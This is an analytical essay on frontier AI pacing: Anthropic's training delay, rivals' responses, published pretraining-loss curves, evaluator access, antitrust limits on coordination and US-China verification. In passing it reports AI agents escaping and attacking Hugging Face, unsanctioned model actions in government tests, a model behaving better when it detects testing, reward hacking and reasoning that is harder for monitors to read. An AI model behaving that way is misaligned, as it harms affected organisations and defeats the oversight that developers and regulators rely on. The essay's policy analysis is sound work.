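Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. His estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's researchers can look for better training methods in the meantime, so the run that begins in January may produce a better model than the one planned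 for November.

Both estimates can be reasonable. Selling a new model six weeks late could cost Anthropic a good deal of business without much affecting which company first automates its research. A rival that cares mainly about sales would therefore see the delay as a larger sacrifice than would a rival that fears recursive self-improvement.

Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic keeps to it while AI takes over AI research, he estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain because they depend on how progress will speed up once AI does most of the research.

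Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have expected the delay to cost the company little, or to improve its standing with regulators and customers.

InfoQ reports that Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff in recent months from building more capable models to alignment, security and monitoring, and that it plans to transfer more than 100 others. The transfers may slow Anthropic more than the delay does, since they are meant to last and include several leaders of research teams. A rival might also hear about them sooner, because people who change jobs talk to former colleagues.

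Outsiders can't check whether pretraining has begun. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would now spend the time on their later training, as it might have done anyway. Others answered that an employee would expose a fake delay, or that Anthropic would not risk its reputation for such a small gain. Both replies are plausible, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would want stronger evidence. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might be able to provide it.

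### What rivals said

Within hours of Amodei's first essay in September, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed pacing, but none named a speed or a date. OpenAI agreed within days to the first of Amodei's three steps, outside evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). This is the clearest case in 2026 of a rival matching what another company had done, but the step barely reduces a developer's lead. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, so the companies had little reason to expect a law to soon make their rivals slow down too.

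Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits on 30 November, a few hours after Anthropic announced its delay. OpenAI had already been working towards the proposal. On 18 November it had published a safety process covering both training and release, and Pachocki had proposed shared limits four days later. Anthropic's announcement may therefore have affected when OpenAI published its proposal, but can't have given it the idea. Unlike Anthropic's delay, the proposal does not slow anyone until others accept it.

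Amodei and OpenAI influenced each other. InfoQ notes that a footnote in Amodei's essay credits OpenAI with assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer. Amodei now wants the law to require such assessments.

Anthropic's delay also partly met David Sacks's dare to slow down without waiting for the government, but Sacks did not give the company credit. In remarks that InfoQ reproduces, he attacked the legislation Anthropic was promoting, which he said would apply to any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. He wrote that today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, so the law would burden much smaller companies and protect the large ones.

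But most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, so for those models the proposed threshold is less than ten times too low, not a hundred times. Sacks may still be right that it would cover too many companies. But his dare had raised the question of whether Anthropic's own delay was sincere, and even a badly drafted bill would not show that it was insincere.

### What rivals did

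Google looked least inclined to slow down. It made four releases in seven weeks, starting with Gemini 4 Argon during OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic kept releasing models too, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within seven weeks of resuming its training.

None of these releases is good evidence of how a company reacted to a rival's pause. Google must have trained most or all of Argon before it heard about OpenAI's second pause, given the usual delay between training and release. But Google's run of releases does show that it was not holding back finished models to reassure competitors.

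Suppose a company changes its plans the day it learns a rival has slowed down, takes two months to train the first model affected, and releases it one to four months after that. The next table shows when the public could first see the result.

| Slowdown | Rivals learn of it | First affected release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | 18 August 2026 | Mid-November 2026 to mid-February 2027 |
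| OpenAI's second pause | 25 September 2026 | Late December 2026 to late March 2027 |
| Anthropic's delay | 30 November 2026 | End of February to end of May 2027 |

The two months are only a guess, but even if the true figure is half that, no model released by 5 December could have been trained in response to Anthropic's delay. Rivals could still have responded by delaying or rushing the release of a finished model, since changing a release date is faster than training a model. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary schedule change.

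### Reactions in China

Chinese readers could follow the announcements closely. InfoQ's article appeared on 1 December and took its headline from an internet user who hoped that Google would crush Anthropic and OpenAI. Other commenters it quotes predict that the companies will stop releasing models but keep developing them in private. Their comments are a poor guide to what Chinese developers or officials think, and InfoQ does not report that anyone in China offered to slow down.

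Since Amodei also wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, a Chinese developer could easily see his whole programme as an attempt to hold China back. Better protection for Anthropic's weights, one of the stated purposes of the delay, would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up. Bush's offer in 1991, by contrast, mainly reduced weapons that the Soviet Union had reason to fear.

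Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Kennedy's June 1963 announcement is an encouraging precedent, but he was offering to stop nuclear tests that both sides could detect. A halt in AI research would be much harder to confirm.

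### Reassurance, opportunity or publicity

OpenAI accepted evaluators, and both companies moved towards waiting periods and shared limits. This is the best evidence that restraint reassured anyone, but the companies may have acted because they saw the same dangers. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with the companies, who said the Hugging Face attack had set off a broader change in how they thought about scaling safely. The article also describes 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. If such incidents frightened both companies, each might have become more careful without any signal from the other. Bush and Gorbachev similarly shared a fear of losing control of Soviet warheads.

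There is even less evidence that anyone took advantage of the slowdowns. They may have been too short to be worth exploiting, and a company that did speed up would have no reason to announce it. If Lifland's estimate is about right, competitors have gained only a few days on Anthropic in the race to dangerous capabilities.

The companies also had something to gain from the publicity. EconoTimes suggests that a slowdown could help them delay stricter laws, keep out smaller rivals, recover some of their spending or hide a lack of progress. The last suggestion fits poorly with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the others are harder to dismiss. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and Nolan describes growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's allies.

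Still, Anthropic's shares had already been trading for 11 days, so the announcement could not have helped with their initial sale. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, accepts in his response to Amodei's second essay that it sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it. He adds that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. A slowdown can be real and also good publicity. Rivals mainly need to know whether Anthropic's next model will actually arrive later.

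The evidence so far fits the explanation that slowing down had little effect on what rivals did at least as well as it fits the other explanations. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in August that "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause" to keep humans in charge. He may be right, but nobody has yet tried a pause long and visible enough to test how rivals would respond.

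The Cold War cases also suggest that whoever slows down first may find out sooner if a rival follows than if it doesn't. Gorbachev publicly matched Bush's withdrawals in eight days, but it took the West twenty years to learn how completely the Soviet Union had ignored Nixon's example. If Google or OpenAI decides to match Anthropic's delay, it can say so at once, but if it uses the delay to get ahead, its rivals may not know until it releases the model.

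## Publishing measurements of unreleased models

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on their unreleased models' *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On 22 November Pachocki released OpenAI's figures, which ran from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model, although he admitted that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Twelve days later Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's curve, which included three unreleased models.

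Neither company asked for anything in return, but Anthropic was under some pressure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic on 30 November to publish its own figures, and to explain why if it thought the measure was poor. Kaplan did both. The companies gave up some secrecy but did not have to slow down, so the exchange is evidence that they will disclose measurements, and much weaker evidence that they will slow down.

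### How pretraining loss works

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a language model predicts the next token at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next word. The tester repeats this for the other words, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

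loss = average of −ln(probability assigned to the correct word)

The probabilities below are invented.

| Word to predict | Weaker model | Its loss | Better model | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| chocolate | 5% | 3.00 | 10% | 2.30 |
| Average | | 2.00 | | 1.47 |

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. No model can achieve this on ordinary text, because people can finish most sentences in several ways. *Perplexity* is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 7.4 for the weaker model and 4.4 for the better one, so the better model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 4.4 equally likely words. OpenAI's chart uses "log-perplexity", another name for the loss.

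The test works only on text that was not in the model's training data, since the model could otherwise reproduce the answers from memory. OpenAI uses code from its private monorepo, a single store for all of the company's code. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, one staff member said that this was still their best test and that they joke that "a model is its monorepo loss".

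*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) puts the loss on this code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. 机器之心 gives figures of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the unreleased model of November. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to giving every correct token a 37% chance, and a loss of 0.732 is equivalent to 48%. The improvement looks small for four years of work because even a weak model can guess much of a program, such as closing brackets and repeated names. A better model therefore has to gain most of its advantage on the difficult parts.

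Cotra and Denain's fitted line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased model is 0.029 better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about two months of progress at the new pace or sixteen months at the old one.

Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test text is short. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern, but mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress at the time, but it can't explain a drop that began in 2026.

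Ord also points out that recent models train on more code, which would improve their loss on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models on code, web pages and other text, and found that the choice of text made little difference to his results. This weakens Ord's objection but can't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

### Limits on loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not train a model past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. It could then train up to the next limit.

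According to 机器之心, he prefers loss to benchmarks because it reflects a wide range of abilities in a single number and does not level off once models pass a test. A company can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage, and before anyone has thought to test for a new ability.

But nobody knows what loss would be dangerous. Du (2024) found that new abilities can appear at lower losses, so researchers can't predict all of them from models with higher losses. Pachocki treats the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as an extrapolation and says he does not know what abilities models might have in it. If OpenAI kept up its 2026 pace, it would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model, and 0.68 after four. That is a good reason to stop and test at intervals, though any particular stopping point might still be unsafe.

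Under a shared limit, a leader that reaches the limit six months before its rival stops, and the rival catches up and then stops too. The leader loses its advantage in pretraining, but nobody overtakes the leader. It therefore no longer needs to know how far ahead it is, only that the rival will stop at the same limit. A leader that mainly fears being overtaken might accept this, but one that wants to stay in front would prefer that everyone slow down equally, which preserves the lead.

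The proposal is still only a method. Aubard notes that it came with no signed agreement and no industry-adopted threshold. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that Pachocki does not say who would judge whether a company has kept to the limit.

### Equal loss, different ability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit. He argues that it doesn't capture what models learn in later training, that companies could manipulate it, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining, and Kaplan's figures show how large those advances can be.

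| Model | Loss, by its developer's own measure | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

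Loss can also start falling much faster without a comparable acceleration in measured ability. 机器之心 reports that METR estimated OpenAI's loss was falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before, but found no comparable acceleration in the company's scores on Epoch's index. A rival that saw loss falling seven times as fast and assumed that ability was rising seven times as fast would badly overestimate OpenAI's progress.

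### Making a model look worse than it is

Under a cap, a company benefits if its loss looks higher than it needs to be. Kaplan thinks a company could arrange this without weakening the finished product. For example, developers usually shrink a model's learning steps towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change this schedule, or train partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so this would cost the company very little. By contrast, to look worse on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

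Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every word containing it, which makes the model's loss infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z and the model assigns each of those a one-in-a-million chance. Its loss would rise from 0.73 to about 0.80, which would hide five months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace. Rivals would then think the model's developer was further behind than it was.

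Larsen and colleagues expect that competent auditors with access to the training code and data would catch blatant cases. The auditors could also train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. But some cases are ambiguous. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which would somewhat change what the models' loss measures.

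### Whether a cap would push companies towards something riskier

Kaplan expects that companies unable to improve their pretrained models would train smaller, cheaper ones with much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. A mistake in one reward can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what its developers want, and more intensive training makes this worse.

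As evidence, Kaplan published misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that went through later training at the same time. Lower scores are better. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67.

He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. Judging a cap would also require comparing two equally capable models, one with better pretraining and the other with more reinforcement learning, but Anthropic's four models differ in overall ability as well.

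OpenAI's main concern is that as pretraining improves, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which developers rely on to see what a model is planning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote when asked to. Kaplan answers that the models that monitor this behaviour will improve too. That may be true, but he does not show that they will improve fast enough.

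Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these would cover advances like o3, which loss alone missed. But companies would have more numbers to dispute, and the research speedup is much harder to measure than loss.

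### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. He fitted a linear formula to data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its pretraining loss and release date.

At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (Ivanov's 95% confidence interval is 35% to 75%). If a cap slowed the leading companies by the same proportion, they would make about six months' worth of progress in a year. The cap would therefore gain almost six months for safety work, or three to eight months across the interval.

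Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would move researchers and chips to later stages of training, which might then advance faster than they did in his data. He therefore describes a halving as the most a cap could achieve. He leaves aside the possibility that companies would manipulate their loss. Open-weight developers can also distil stronger closed models, which may explain some of the improvement at fixed loss, and a leader cannot do this in the same way.

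OpenAI's history suggests that the effect of a cap would depend heavily on its timing. Between GPT-4o and o3, a cap just below those models' loss would hardly have slowed the company. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A cap in late 2026 would have interrupted rapid progress.

Larsen and colleagues also describe a problem they call overhang. During a cap, researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that nobody could fully use. If a cap lasted six months and methods kept improving at the 2026 pace, OpenAI could afterwards go from a loss of 0.73 to about 0.65 in a single step. A rival that broke the agreement could make the same jump, and a thief could take the unused methods, so the reward for cheating would grow the longer the cap lasted.

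Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for a company to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. If so, a cap on loss would not prevent the development that worries its supporters most. They still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay is useful and companies could add to the rules later. They would like it much better if it also limited research into pretraining methods.

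### Why the curves do not reveal the gap

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own text and in their own units.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest model | GPT-3.5: 0.99 | Claude 1: 0.313 |
| Best released model | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2: 0.237 |
| Unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.732 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's figures are lower, but that does not mean it is ahead. O’Shei (2026) explains in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss depends on how a model divides text into tokens, the size of its vocabulary and the text in the test. If a token is four characters long on average, a loss of 0.90 per token is the same as 0.225 per character. Code is usually more predictable than prose, and one company's code may be tidier than another's.

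Comparing percentage declines doesn't solve the problem, because neither company knows the lowest loss possible on its text. OpenAI's loss has fallen by 26% since GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's by 28% since Claude 1. If the lowest possible losses were 0.6 for OpenAI and 0.1 for Anthropic, OpenAI would have achieved 66% of its possible reduction and Anthropic 41%. If they were 0.3 and 0.2, OpenAI would have achieved 37% and Anthropic 78%.

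Each company does learn something about the other's rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models improved by 0.013 between August and November, about three times as fast as its released models improved from March 2023 to February 2025. This comparison relies on only three models, but it gives OpenAI a reason not to assume that Anthropic is still advancing at its old rate. That is useful even without knowing the size of the gap, because a wrong guess about pace was the largest source of error in estimates of hidden models.

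A company could try to estimate the gap by comparing released models on a public benchmark and then adding each side's progress since, but it would have to convert a fall in loss into a gain in ability, which OpenAI's own models show is unreliable. Anthropic's capability index doesn't help either, because it has no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. OpenAI can't easily calculate that score, because the index relies mostly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, according to the online reference page *Epoch AI*.

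To make their loss measurements comparable, companies would have to test their models on the same text. None of the models could have trained on that text, so it would have to be secret or very recent. It should include several kinds of writing, because a company may have trained its models more heavily on one kind. The companies would also have to report loss per character or byte, and agree on when in training to measure it.

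Ivanov did much of this for open-weight models, using text written after all of them were trained and adjusting for their different tokenizers. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could "pretty easily" build a shared test for the leading companies. Getting unreleased models tested on it is probably harder, because a company would have to give outsiders access or run the test itself and convince others of the results.

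A comparable number might not slow the race, though. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, two companies that learn they are almost level can take larger risks than they would if they didn't know. Companies that learn only each other's trend avoid that danger, but one that sees its rival suddenly improving faster may also decide to hurry.

By 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers known to have published such curves. Google had not, although Mowshowitz had named it in his appeal and some readers of Kaplan's post had called on it to do the same. Google's October report described steady progress on an internal capability index, which is a different measure. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers had not published comparable histories of their unreleased models either. Outsiders can measure the loss of Chinese pretrained models, as Ivanov did, but only after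 the developers release the weights.

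## Checking a rival's claims: evaluators, competition law and governments

When OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves, their rivals had to trust the numbers. A company can mislead people without inventing anything by publishing accurate figures for every model except its best one. It may also describe the same progress differently to investors, who like to hear that progress is speeding up, and to regulators, who may find that alarming.

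In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, read by METR, that put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

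METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Progress had continued since the summer, so the company did not contradict itself. But without METR's access, outsiders would not have known how close the judgment had been in August.

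### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine how a company trains its models, report incidents and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give METR employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

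METR publishes its results instead of reporting to a regulator or to Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic can remove confidential information before publication. In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose any such removal and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the removed information. Anthropic could therefore withhold the evidence for an unwelcome finding, but it could not stop METR from reporting the removal.

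Anthropic seems to have gone further than its competitors. OpenAI agreed to the idea of embedded evaluators in September. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had visited OpenAI for three weeks solely to look for weaknesses in its monitoring of internal agents. METR has also tried out risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but its list of partners does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

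Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Some of its staff have close social ties to people who work at those companies, and Gyges traces part of its funding to investors in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't turn away its supervisor, who works for the government.

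METR's conduct since then answers part of this criticism. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and drew attention to the redactions, although it recognised that it could lose access for such criticism. It has also secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can hire more people. But it still can't insist on seeing anything, which is the more serious weakness if rivals are to rely on its word.

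### What METR could and could not confirm

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out its November assessment. A team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Brinsa, they did not ask to try the unreleased models, so their conclusions depend on Anthropic's records being accurate and complete.

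Not everyone on the team agreed that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The estimated speedup on Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities.

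METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A rival that saw only the polls would have badly overestimated the company's progress, because staff who prepare an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the chips to run it.

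Anthropic redacted evidence that included estimates of progress in training methods, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That argument serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but it is also sound, because a better training method would help a rival catch up and leave Anthropic less time to slow down.

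Rivals still learned how several internal models scored and when most of Anthropic's staff first got access to them. They also learned that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that METR had found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent progress from speeding up further. These findings could encourage a competitor that is unsure whether to spend heavily on automating its own research, even though they reveal none of Anthropic's methods. Knowing that an atomic bomb could work helped Soviet scientists in a similar way.

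Outsiders can also extract more from a redacted report than its authors put in. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes only 1.46 times as fast. To double the rate of progress, a company also has to double its research computing power. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to do this and, assuming it did, estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A rival convinced by this would buy more chips for experiments as well as giving its researchers better AI.

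METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. For anyone hoping to verify a slowdown, this was the biggest disappointment in METR's work, because if a company promises to move chips from capabilities to safety, its rivals will want someone to confirm that it has.

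Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about verification is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. Some promises about pace are easier to check. An evaluator can look up whether a company waited 14 days before using a new model for research, even though it can't settle whether the company is being careful enough.

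### Confirming a lead without revealing how it was won

An evaluator trusted by two companies could tell them how far apart they are without revealing how either trains its models. Suppose companies A and B agree to ask only whether A's best model three months ago was at least as good as B's best model is today. The evaluator tests B's best internal model and A's internal models from the past year on the same secret tasks. If A had a model four months ago that scored as high as B's best does now, the answer is yes. The evaluator tells both companies only this answer. It concerns how long ago A reached B's current level, so it is only a guide to how long B will need to reach A's.

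Even yes-or-no answers reveal a lot if there are enough of them. If B knows only that it is up to eight months behind, it can work out the gap to within a month by asking three well-chosen questions. The companies would therefore have to agree in advance on which questions to ask and how often.

Two AI companies could use cryptography to compare scores without showing them to anyone. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing their wealth to each other or to anyone else. But Yao's method can't stop either side from lying, so the companies would still need an evaluator to check that the scores were real and came from their best models.

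The hardest part is making sure neither company has left a model out. An evaluator could add up all the computation a company's chips did in a month and compare the total with what the declared training runs, experiments and customer traffic needed. A large unexplained remainder might come from a hidden model. This comparison would require the same kind of records as the check that Anthropic dropped.

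METR already does some of what such an intermediary would have to do. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions, four of which Anthropic had made to protect intellectual property. It judged that publishing the missing passages would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote each company a private report, and let the companies approve which non-public evidence it shared. So METR may already know roughly how some rivals' internal models compare, but it can't tell the companies without their permission.

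### When coordination becomes collusion

Using such an intermediary could create legal risk under competition law (called antitrust in the United States). In 2015 the EU's highest court held that a consulting firm could be liable for helping to run a cartel even though it didn't sell the products involved. An evaluator that passed companies' plans between them, or policed a private agreement to slow down, might face a similar accusation.

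In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the treaty that governs the single market prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and mentions limits on "technical development". A company that breaks the American law may have to pay its victims three times their losses, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. The table gives a rough idea of the risk for different kinds of coordination.

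| What the companies do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety tests and reports of accidents | Low | Each still decides what to build and sell |
| Publish figures for past models | Low | Customers and new competitors can see them too |
| Jointly ask a legislature for a speed limit | Low | American law protects joint petitions to government |
| Publicly promise to slow down if a named rival does | Uncertain | Authorities may see an invitation to collude |
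| Privately exchange training schedules or release dates | High | Each can adjust its plans to the other's |
| Agree on a maximum pace or a joint pause | High | It limits what customers can buy, and when |

The conditional promise in the fourth row is the simplest way to begin a joint slowdown, but it may carry legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission accused the American company Valassis of using its chief executive's remarks on an investor call to invite its only major competitor to stop a price war, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. A promise about AI safety is different from one about prices, but a company's lawyers may still prefer it to be vague.

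Governments have also taken action against companies that agreed to hold back technology. In 1969 the American Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and the carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

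AI companies would argue that their agreement protects the public, whereas the carmakers' agreements harmed it, but American courts may reject that defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against engineers who had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices might lead to dangerous buildings. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was unsafe.

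EU law is more permissive. It lets companies restrict competition if consumers share the benefits, the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let manufacturers agree to stop selling their least efficient washing machines. But in 2013 the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan to close five old coal-fired power stations because it thought the environmental benefits were worth less than the rise in electricity prices. The benefits of an AI slowdown would be much harder to measure than those of closing a power station.

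The government support that Amodei asks for could take several forms. Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption for agreements about AI safety. The American government could also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims if officials supervise the agreement and the attorney general finds that nothing less restrictive would work. It used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A law that set the same limit on the speed of AI development for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement.

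### The White House accord and the hotline with China

The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, according to Mascellino. President Trump's support does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by saying that government officials had known and approved. The signatories can probably discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities, but they would take a serious risk by discussing when to release their next models.

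The accord's outside auditors would check controls such as those meant to stop models from hacking other organisations, but not how fast a company develops AI. As Basu sums up the accord's terms, companies are to press ahead, project optimism and "police" themselves.

According to Amodei, the White House also took steps during a Chinese state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an early call could help convince the Chinese government that the attack was an accident. But a hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

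An honest accident report could reveal a little about how capable a country's models are, because an escape that required great skill implies a skilled model. But a government that wanted to hide its progress could choose not to report the accident.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would probably rely on checking chips, although each way of checking misses something. Chips are a likely choice because training needs many of them and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

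| Check | What it can reveal | Hidden work it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip sales | Who owns large numbers of new chips | Smuggled chips, or chips from an undeclared factory |
| Satellite images and power records | Large new data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is doing |
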